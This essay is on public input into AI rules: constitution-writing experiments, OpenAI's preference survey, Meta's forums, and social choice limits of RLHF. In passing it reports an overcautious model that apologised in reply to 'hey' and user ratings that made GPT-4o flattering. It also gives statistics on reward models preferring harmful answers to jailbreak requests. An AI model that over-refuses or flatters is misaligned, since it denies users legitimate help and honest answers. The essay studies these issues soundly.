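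Poor design made resistance easier. Most Televotes were single events, and no official had to respond by any particular date. The team could have asked Honolulu's mayor to promise, before the poll, that he would publish his reasons if he rejected the result. He might have refused, but the team would then have known his position before printing the brochures. Becker and Ohlin describe a German method, the planning cell, in which a panel of citizens works on a local problem. Its inventor, Peter Dienel, told them that towns that commission one informally bind themselves to the result. Towns that would dislike the answer presumably do not commission one, so the method's record offers little evidence about how to persuade a reluctant government.

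### The record since the 1990s

The internet made it much easier to take part but did little to get public input used in decisions. In 2012, the Dutch scholar Jan van Dijk reviewed 25 years of digital democracy and found that people had far better access to political information, but that their online debates had no perceptible effect on the decisions of political institutions.

Kalix, a small town in northern Sweden, was a partial exception. According to Becker and Ohlin, a newly elected council had promised to consult residents about making the town centre greener. In 2000 it asked them in general terms whether they wanted change, and about 8 per cent of adults took part. It then asked whether taxes should go up, stay the same or come down, and 52 per cent took part, over a quarter of them online. Residents accepted a small increase. For the next two years the council spent 3 million kronor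 a year on programmes that residents wanted and that it probably would not have chosen by itself. This is only one town, and the second round may have benefited from publicity for the first, but turnout clearly depended on what the council asked.

Broader evidence comes from Spain, where Joan Font and colleagues (2016) followed 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes. Officials carried out about a third of the proposals in full, a third in part and a third not at all. When they altered or dropped a proposal, they usually gave no explanation. The odds of full adoption were twice as high for proposals from permanent arrangements, such as a regular public vote on part of a budget, as for proposals from temporary ones. If a proposal from a temporary process had a 1 in 3 chance of full adoption, one from a permanent process would have a 1 in 2 chance. This supports the lesson of Reading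 and Alaska, although governments may also be more willing to make a process permanent when they like its results.

AmericaSpeaks, a non-profit, turned the electronic town meeting into a professional service. It seated hundreds or thousands of people at small tables with facilitators, and they voted on wireless keypads. In New York in 2002, 4,500 people discussed six plans for rebuilding the World Trade Center site and overwhelmingly rejected them. Officials soon scrapped all six, apparently in response, though some observers thought the plans had no chance even before the meeting.

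The organisation's meetings on rebuilding New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina are harder to judge. Lee (2019), in *21st Century Town Hall Meetings in the 1990s and 2000s*, describes one in January 2007 where she helped to run a table. Satellite links joined residents with people whom the storm had displaced to Dallas, Houston and Atlanta. The authorities approved the $14.5 billion rebuilding plan, but a study for the foundations that funded the meetings found that local leaders mainly wanted public support for the plan and cared little about improving it. Some had not looked at the preliminary report on citizens' recommendations.

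Honolulu's mayor ignored a result he did not like. In New Orleans, the organisers tested the options so carefully beforehand that an unwelcome result was unlikely. A decision can therefore match the public's stated wishes almost perfectly even when the public had very little influence on it. Lee argues that sponsors often used such meetings to calm opposition to spending cuts and redevelopment, which would explain why governments and companies paid for them but showed little interest in the recommendations.

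AmericaSpeaks closed in January 2014, after 19 years and more than 100 large meetings. It had depended entirely on grants and contracts, and public relations firms were selling their own versions of public engagement. Its 2010 meetings on the federal budget had also angered critics on the left, who accused it of scaring people into cutting pensions, and on the right, who accused it of scaring them into raising taxes. Peter Levine, a member of its board, concluded that the people who really cared about open-ended public deliberation had little money to pay for it.

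## How does public input shape AI systems today?

The public influences the rules for AI models mainly by giving advice. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI should behave, and each has decided for itself what to do with the answers. Raters and users also influence models every day through RLHF, but they judge individual model responses rather than the rules and policies that the companies meant these consultations to inform.

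The companies pay for this work themselves, so it does not depend on outside grants as AmericaSpeaks did. But they also choose the questions and judge the results, though their own power is at stake. Officials in Hawaii were least receptive to the public on questions that affected their own power.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a June 2023 pilot in which members of the US public ranked the risks of AI. OpenAI worked on it with the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say over AI. Later that year the Project and Anthropic recruited 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot, and this time the organisers would train a model on the result.

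They could do so because of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a second model, the grader, picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many such choices then guide the training, much as people's ratings do in RLHF. The principles affect the grader's choices, so whoever writes them influences how the finished model behaves. Until then, Anthropic's employees had written the principles.

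For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used a survey company to find participants who matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools did not track. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, people had submitted statements that made no sense. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But it is much easier to have heard of ChatGPT than to have talked about generative AI recently. The sample probably represented people who were already following AI, and missed many who are affected by it but take no interest in it.

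Participants saw short statements about how the AI should behave and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start things off, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The published average of 34 seems to come from dividing by the number of statements instead.)

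Participants could raise points that the organisers had not thought of, which no QUBE subscriber could do. The Collective Intelligence Project still decided which statements to keep. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, leaving only 275 statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. AI agents can now send messages by themselves, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a real policy question.

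### How Polis finds agreement

The votes took place on Polis, an open-source platform that governments and others use to find out what large groups think. Polis treats the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It uses a statistical technique called principal components analysis to find the two voting patterns that best separate people. It then plots each person as a dot on a flat map based on those patterns, so people who vote alike end up close together.

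A second technique, k-means clustering, divides the dots into groups. It starts with a few trial centres, assigns each dot to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the middle of its dots. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The software has no data on anyone's party or age and groups people only by their votes. Here it found two groups.

The organisers then scored each statement by what Polis calls group-aware consensus. With two groups, this is:

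score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The shares are estimates, because nobody votes on every statement. Suppose group A contains 80 per cent of the participants. If 95 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B agree with a statement, it has the support of 90 per cent of all participants and a score of 0.67. A statement that 86 per cent of each group agree with has less support overall but a higher score, 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would have gone into the constitution.

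This rule protects a small group from a large one. Even if everyone in group A supported a statement, it needed the support of at least 72 per cent of group B. But the rule also excludes statements that divide the groups. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither passed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve. Other statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because hardly anyone supported them.

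The team based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they worried that their training method might not work on a document of a very different length. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the length of the company's document limited how much public input was included.

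The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader. For example, three statements about racism and sexism became one principle. Every principle that passed counted equally, no matter how many people had submitted the idea or supported it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists these judgment calls and notes that the team was unsure whether it should have removed the duplicates.

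### Did the public's model behave differently?

The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on impartiality, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's staff more often described what it should avoid.

To see whether this mattered, the team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

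| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores, also used in chess, rate models from head-to-head comparisons. A 22-point lead means people would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution as the more harmless one about 53 times in 100, a difference few users would notice. Huang and colleagues describe the difference as barely statistically significant, although Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

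The clearest difference was in social bias. The team tested whether each model fell back on a stereotype when a question gave too little information to answer. The public's model did better on all nine kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability. The improvement on disability was comparatively large, which fits what participants had asked for. But the team trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference may be due to chance variation in training.

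When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model refused political questions more often, so its answers resembled those of every American political group less, by two to three percentage points. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which should not share their opinions, so the lower resemblance need not mean that the model failed to represent them.

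Huang and colleagues point out that none of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. They also used the same set of training requests for both models, so few of the requests may have been relevant to some of the public's principles. Anthropic later called this choice "likely a mistake".

The participants had no influence over some very important choices. The first versions of both models were so overcautious that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. The team fixed this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data. That weight, which only engineers saw, affected the model's tone more than most of the written principles did. User ratings similarly helped to make GPT-4o flatter people.

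Both models were for research. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses in training a model it released.

### Who writes Claude's constitution now?

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Unlike the old one, which was a list of separate principles, it explains the company's reasoning at length, because Anthropic thinks models handle unfamiliar situations better when they understand why it wants something. Claude uses the text to produce training conversations and to rank possible answers. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as the "final authority" on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and *Claude's Constitution*, the version on the company's website in late November, keeps that description.

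The announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. For later versions, Anthropic expects to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, among others. By the company's account, earlier Claude models had a clearer role in the drafting than the general public did.

In *In Claude We Trust?*, Shany (2026) asked what might go wrong, in surveillance or armed conflict for example, because the new constitution does not explicitly name human rights. The public constitution of 2023 did name some, including freedom, equality and protection against discrimination, and a thousand Americans had agreed that such a principle belonged in it. Nobody can say whether a second public process would have put these rights into the new constitution.

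Shany also criticised how hard the document is to read. Anthropic wrote its 84 pages primarily for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reproduces his objection that the company had not explained why it expected people to be uninterested in the details, and his view that it should have written a version for the public. This seems right, because people can't object to a rule they don't understand, and writing that version would take Anthropic very little effort.

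The blogger Zvi begins *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* by asking how and when the constitution will change, which he thinks is the first question anyone should ask about a constitution. Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and invites criticism, but its announcement gives no procedure for outsiders to propose or block amendments.

Anthropic still asks people about AI, and on a much larger scale than in 2023. Its *Societal Impacts* page reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users accepted an invitation to describe how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The research team says it uses findings from its studies to change Claude's behaviour.

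That is about 80 times as many people as took part in 2023, but they were all Claude users and they selected themselves. CBS's phone-in poll showed that a large number of answers helps little when respondents select themselves. An open invitation is still a good way to discover hopes and complaints that nobody at the company had thought of, as Alaska's open telephone lines were. It would be a poor way to choose between two rules, because it leaves out everyone who avoids Claude or has never heard of it.

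### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people by February 2025, when it released a new version of its Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. Its first full attempt to carry people's preferences all the way into the document followed that August. It worked like this:

1. OpenAI recruited over 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, although they could write in their own language.
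2. Each person reviewed between five and 20 requests on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do. Each request came with four answers. OpenAI had generated three of them to cover a range of realistic opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.
3. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their ranking. They also scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own.
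4. A model that OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker read the Spec and ranked the same four answers by how well they followed it.
5. Researchers looked at where the two rankings differed and drafted changes to the Spec.
6. OpenAI's staff reviewed the drafts and decided which to adopt.

Participants ranked answers to sample requests and never had to read the Spec itself. This was an improvement on asking about principles, because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should be fair, and people find out that they disagree only when they see an example. Huang and colleagues had suggested showing people examples for much the same reason. However, OpenAI chose all the requests and answers. Participants who thought that all four answers to a request missed the point could say so in writing, but still had to rank them.

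OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers usually compare rankings pair by pair. Four answers make six pairs, so if the ranker swaps only a person's first and second choices, the two agree on five pairs out of six, or 83 per cent. A ranker that guessed at random would agree on half. If OpenAI counted this way, a typical participant disagreed with the ranker on roughly one pair per request.

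The 80 per cent would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for how often two participants agreed with each other. If that were also about 80 per cent, no single set of rules could do much better. The ranking model might also have agreed with people even if the Spec had been badly written, since OpenAI notes that it had previously trained the model on human preference data. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

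Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Most disagreements concerned what a model should be willing to say about politics, sexual or graphic material, and pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to agreeing with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked them against what participants had written. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, an inference the automatic method missed. But one researcher cannot read every response to a large survey, so larger surveys would have to rely more on the automatic method. OpenAI conceded that this might make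 the process less legitimate, because people find the automated steps harder to follow.

The participants did not see the final proposals. Someone who ranks a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory first has not necessarily agreed to a general rule about conspiracy theories. Hawaii's Televoters also agreed that school tests mattered without agreeing on what the tests should be for.

### What did OpenAI adopt?

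OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, where people wanted what OpenAI already intended but the Spec's wording was unclear, and changes of principle. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside. The table shows three proposals that LLMBase, a website about AI models, described.

| Subject | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified | The old wording left it unclear what the model could write |
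| Political content tailored to particular people | Rejected, despite substantial support | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, despite support | It needed more research and product development |

OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content. The danger comes from millions of persuasive letters, each tailored to its reader, and nobody could judge that danger from a single letter, which would seem like a useful service.

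OpenAI's reasoning about erotica is less satisfactory. The company pointed out that participants had judged the answers without considering children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on a chatbot. But OpenAI designed the survey, and it could have given participants a page of arguments on each side and some time to think, as Televote did, and then asked again. If participants had still wanted the change, OpenAI would have had to rely on its other reasons for delay.

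OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy. Users and businesses building on the model cannot override the hard rules at the top, but they can override the defaults further down. So the public has most influence over settings that individual users can often change for themselves, and least over the rules that nobody outside the company can change. This makes sense for a rule against helping to build a bomb, but less sense for a disputed rule about political speech.

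Even so, OpenAI published the results, the data and some of its reasons for saying no, which is more than most of the officials in the Spanish study did. Outsiders who think OpenAI was wrong about erotica can respond to the reasons it gave.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the company's normal procedure for updating the Spec. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a cross-company group approves the final version. Public feedback is one regular source of updates, along with problems that staff find in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment, but it reported no new survey.

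### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums are much closer to Fishkin's deliberative poll, and Meta intends their participants to be representative of the wider population. The two deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, one of them on generative AI, gave good evidence that discussion changes individual views. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included discussion between participants, and Huang and colleagues thought their own process would have been better with it.

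The forums were less impressive in how Meta used their results. Ovadya and colleagues say that the forums inform Meta's policies and product decisions, but most market research also informs a company's decisions. If Meta had promised a public response to each result, it would be easier to tell what difference the forums made.

Meta has given up more control than this through its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about whether individual posts on Meta's platforms should stay up. But Meta can ignore the Board's advice on broader policy. Meta also did not design the Board to represent the public, and the forums that are supposed to do so can only advise.

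### How much authority did the companies give away?

Ovadya and colleagues proposed a scale that measures how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels engineers use to describe self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, which chooses the subject and interprets the results |
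| L2 | Produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules it set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is feasible |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as the release of a new model |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place |

They place Meta's forums at L1 and say the 2023 experiment was arguably L1 too. OpenAI's survey came later, but it fits the same description. The new Claude constitution looks more like L0, because advice from experts is not a democratic process. Here is how the same cases compare on the four questions from the start.

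| Case | Who was heard | What they could say | Time to think | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults familiar with AI | Vote on statements and add their own | No discussion | Nobody, though the team trained a research model |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in 19 countries who read English | Rank four ready-made answers and explain why | No discussion | Nobody, though OpenAI adopted some changes |
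| Meta's forums | Samples intended to be representative | Discuss a subject, then answer questions | Discussion first | Nobody |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Staff, outside experts and Claude models | Comment on the text | Varied | Anthropic, as the author |
| Anthropic's user study, 2026 | Nearly 81,000 volunteers | Describe their hopes and fears | Up to the user | Nobody |

The samples are better than those of most phone-in polls, and participants in 2023 had far more control of the agenda than QUBE's viewers did. The last column resembles what people who worked on Televotes experienced.

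Moving to L2 would be a smaller change than it sounds. Ovadya and colleagues note that the 2023 experiment could have qualified for L2 if Anthropic had fixed, before anyone voted, how it would merge the statements and on what grounds it could reject them. Anthropic could still have refused a dangerous or unworkable principle, but it could not have left one out just because somebody preferred the old wording.

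They also warn against climbing the scale too quickly, because a binding decision from a poor process can be worse than no process. By that standard, OpenAI was right not to bind itself to the 2025 survey, because the participants had not discussed the issues or weighed one principle against another.

### Why developers keep the final say

Some of the reasons are practical. The company has information that participants lack, such as how people misuse its products and what it can train a model to do. The 2023 team doubted that they could have trained their models without close help from the engineers who invented the method. Even if a public decision were binding, those engineers would have to carry it out, and somebody would have to be able to check that they had.

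OpenAI's Spec usually describes how the company wants its models to behave up to three months ahead. A public consultation that takes six months to plan and run could therefore finish after the company had replaced both the model and the rule. This is a reason to ask the public about questions that will stay relevant for longer, such as how a model should treat political persuasion, and to let staff settle the details.

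In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic argues that Claude should accept correction for now because nobody can yet verify whether an AI's values are good enough for it to act without human checks. Anthropic also admits that an AI that always obeyed would be dangerous, because it would be only as good as the people controlling it. Both points are persuasive, but they concern whether people should be able to correct the model. They do not show that a company should choose the model's values alone, and the second is a reason to involve more people in that choice.

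Other critics doubt that the public needs a vote on these matters, and some argue that adults should decide for themselves how to use AI. OpenAI is sympathetic to this argument, which is why so much of its Spec consists of defaults that users can change. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most of the decisions. They think the case for a collective decision is strongest when a company's choice seriously affects other people who cannot easily avoid the effects.

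That test separates the two requests that OpenAI turned down or put off. Erotica for a consenting adult mostly concerns that adult, so personal choice within safety limits may be enough. Tailored political persuasion affects everyone under the government it helps elect, including people who never use a chatbot. The public therefore has a stronger claim to decide on political persuasion, but asking individuals which answer they preferred was a poor way to make that decision.

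A second objection is that elected governments should make the rules. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments are often slow, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments would use the power to entrench themselves. These are good reasons for companies to consult people now, but a company's survey is not a substitute for law, because participants who are ignored can't remove the company's leaders the way voters can remove a government. They can only complain or stop using the product.

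Shareholders may also object to giving up control, and some people fear that public processes would slow AI development and help less democratic countries catch up. Ovadya and colleagues answer that public trust has commercial value and that well-designed processes need not be slow. Their first point is probably true when the public wants something that costs a company little. It will be tested when people ask for a rule that would cost a company a lot of money. A company that wanted to be believed could say beforehand what it would do in that case.

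## What is lost when many people's preferences are combined into one?

A single result cannot include everything that people said, and what it leaves out depends on the rule used to combine the answers. Even if a government or an AI company could ask everyone at once, with perfect questions and honest answers, it would still have to choose a rule, and different rules can pick different winners from the same answers. Some sets of answers produce a demand that nobody could meet when they are combined.

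### Three sensible voters and an impossible budget

A town with a balanced budget asks three residents three questions.

| | Cut taxes? | Keep current spending? | Balance the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | No | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pete | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose three residents of a town vote separately on proposals to cut taxes, maintain services and avoid borrowing. Each resident has a workable plan. Nora would cut taxes and services, Omar would cut taxes and borrow to maintain services, and Pete would leave everything alone. Each proposal wins by two to one, but the town cannot carry out all three.

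Newspapers sometimes blame voters when their combined preferences are inconsistent. In *private opinion polls*, Levine discusses a New York Times poll in which people wanted lower taxes, no spending cuts and a smaller deficit. The public was supposedly ill-informed and hypocritical, but Levine replies that few individuals had probably contradicted themselves. This is possible because three proposals can each win up to two-thirds of the vote without anyone backing all three. If each won 70 per cent, at least 10 per cent of voters must have backed all three.

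Some people probably do want incompatible things. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025) describe a long-standing finding that Americans seem to want both lower taxes and more public services. One theory is that people underestimate what policies cost because they can't easily see where the money comes from. If a pollster publishes only the totals, readers can't tell whether voters are confused or disagree with each other.

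The problem extends beyond budgets. List (2011) shows in *The Logical Space of Democracy* that for all but the simplest decisions, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions, never adopt a position that most people reject, and always give a complete and consistent answer. The town could overrule one of its majorities or leave one question open. If it leaves taxes open, last year's rates will presumably stay in force, so Pete gets his way.

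Levine would rather ask a group to talk and agree on a plan. Choosing between whole budgets does rule out impossible combinations, but the majorities can still go round in a circle:

- Nora prefers service cuts, then borrowing (which still gives her a tax cut), then no change.
- Omar prefers borrowing, then no change, then service cuts.
- Pete prefers no change, then service cuts, then borrowing, because he hates debt.

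Service cuts beat borrowing by two to one, borrowing beats no change, and no change beats service cuts. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give great power to whoever chairs the meeting, because a different order of votes would produce a different budget. A chair who wants no change can put service cuts against borrowing first, and then put the winner, service cuts, against no change. This is agenda control without adding or removing any options.

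### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer rule could avoid the trouble. He considered every possible rule that turns people's rankings into a ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
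- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinions of a third.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining preferences meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting between pairs fails the second condition, that the group's ranking be consistent, as the town discovered.

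Arrow's theorem shows that every rule for combining people's rankings breaks one of the theorem's conditions for some possible set of rankings, but those rankings may never occur. Some scholars, following William Riker, therefore went too far in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion, a view reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). For example, when an odd number of people choose a room temperature, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycle and the middle person's favourite wins. Some evidence suggests that discussion can bring people's rankings closer to this pattern, which is another point in favour of deliberative polls.

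The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. If people grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", ordering the options by their median grade meets versions of all five conditions. Late in life Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left out grading. But grading works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". Measuring how strongly people feel can also help, although someone then has to decide how many mild preferences equal one strong one.

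Most voting systems and the usual form of RLHF give up the last condition, so people's opinions of a third option can affect the choice between the other two.

### How RLHF turns disagreement into one score

In RLHF, a reward model learns from raters' comparisons to give every answer a score. Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that A beats B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

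Here *e* is about 2.718. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives the leader 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. The software starts with guessed scores, uses the formula to calculate how probable the raters' actual choices would be, and adjusts the scores until those choices are as probable as it can make them.

If 55 of 100 raters prefer A to B and these are the only answers, the best fit puts A 0.2 points ahead. The score would be the same whether all 100 people found the choice nearly a toss-up or two camps were each completely certain. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating such disagreement as noise, when it may reflect conflicting but valid views.

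Adding a third answer makes the problem worse. Suppose 55 raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But a Borda count, which gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second, gives A 110 points, B 145 and C 45, so B wins.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to raters who disagree ranks the answers in the same order as a Borda count.

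| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No single set of scores can match all three comparisons. Everyone prefers B to C, so B's score has to be far above C's, while A beats C only narrowly. The best compromise puts B about half a point above A, so the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A.

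The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn evenly at random, and a model free to give any answer any score. Real reward models are neural networks trained on limited data, so the Borda count is only a guide to what they do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes two important differences. First, because a network's scores all depend on the same internal settings, it can in theory score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Second, many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. The model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which would reverse the result and make A the winner.

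B may still be the better choice for a chatbot that serves everyone, because no rater put it last, whereas 45 of the 100 put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours widely acceptable answers, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every way of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule. Developers would do better to choose that rule deliberately than to get it by accident from a formula.

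B's victory looks less deserved if C is just a clumsier version of B, which would fit the rankings, since all 100 raters put C directly after B. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45, so B would have won only because someone added an inferior copy of it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) warns that near-copies may be common when people compare a chatbot's responses. One remedy in Halpern and colleagues' survey is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, which requires someone to define "close".

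### Strong feelings and lost variety

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of federal aid for low-income students. Suppose a paragraph about the grants would lose 80 users one point of benefit each and gain 20 poorer users 50 points each. Including it would add 920 points overall, but users would vote against it 80 to 20.

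Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not help, because the researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from them. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a developer asked people how strongly they felt, people would have a reason to exaggerate, much as mildly annoyed viewers had a reason to turn Beer's dial to zero.

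The last stage of RLHF, which trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, can make it choose an answer with a slightly higher score almost every time. In the example, B scores 0.53 points higher than A. If the original chatbot gave the two answers equally often, light training would raise B's share to 63 per cent. Training ten times as strong would raise it to about 99.5 per cent, although 55 of the 100 raters preferred A. Halpern and colleagues call this loss of variety preference collapse. Developers limit it by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, so the size of that penalty also affects whose preferences the answers reflect.

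### Could another rule do better?

Researchers have proposed several alternatives, which would treat the same 100 people very differently.

| Approach | Answer that people would get |
|---|---|
| Borda count, as in idealised RLHF | B |
| Counting head-to-head wins | A |
| Following one rater chosen at random | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| A separate model for each camp | A for the 55, B for the 45 |
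| Most points per person in the less satisfied camp | B |

Most of the evidence for newer methods of combining preferences is mathematical. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* reports that developers rarely use social choice mechanisms, the formal rules researchers have designed for collective decisions, in RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that some of the newer methods are not yet settled practice.

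Conitzer and colleagues propose that a jury rank each set of answers. The developer would use a published voting rule to combine the jurors' rankings, then train the reward model on the result. This costs more per set, because a budget for 100,000 rankings covers 100,000 sets with one rater each but only 10,000 with a jury of ten.

The developer would also have to choose the voting rule, and Conitzer and colleagues show how much can depend on it. In their example, 23 people vote: four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. C wins a Borda count by 25 points to B's 24. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes transfer to those voters' second choices, A wins. B wins under ranked pairs, which here breaks a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority. A developer who saw the votes before choosing a rule could pick any winner and truthfully say that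 the public had voted for it. The developer therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the votes.

Raters can manipulate most rules too. As with the room temperatures, a rater can shift an average by exaggerating, but not the middle score. However, an honest opinion may not affect the middle score either. If two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly gives it 3, the middle score is still 6. When critics objected that people could manipulate his count, Borda reportedly answered that he had designed it for honest people, but AI companies cannot assume that every rater is honest.

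*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which no one gains by lying about their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. This method is fair on average and gives minorities a share of the results, but it is a bad way to set a safety rule because sooner or later it will pick someone reckless.

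Nash learning from human feedback keeps the head-to-head results instead of reducing them to one score. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat. In the town example, where the three budgets beat each other in a cycle, it would choose each budget a third of the time. Under one standard set of assumptions, it keeps the worst possible loss of overall benefit as low as any rule can, while the worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as bad. But when one answer beats every other, Nash learning always picks it, so in the example where 45 people rank the winner last, they would get their last choice every time.

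**Modelling disagreement.** Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that gave each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or were judging different things. In the test data, some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless it was. The table shows how often each model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one for jailbreaks, which are requests written to get round a chatbot's safety training. It also shows how often each model's rankings matched people's judgements of which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful.

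| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its range roughly halved the harmful choices but lowered helpfulness by two points. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the same model picked the harmful answer 32.1 per cent of the time, so detecting disagreement helped only when the scoring took it into account. They tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them. Judging by the low end also gives an answer's harshest critics the most influence. This makes sense for instructions on making a weapon, but it could make a chatbot avoid any subject that offends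 someone.

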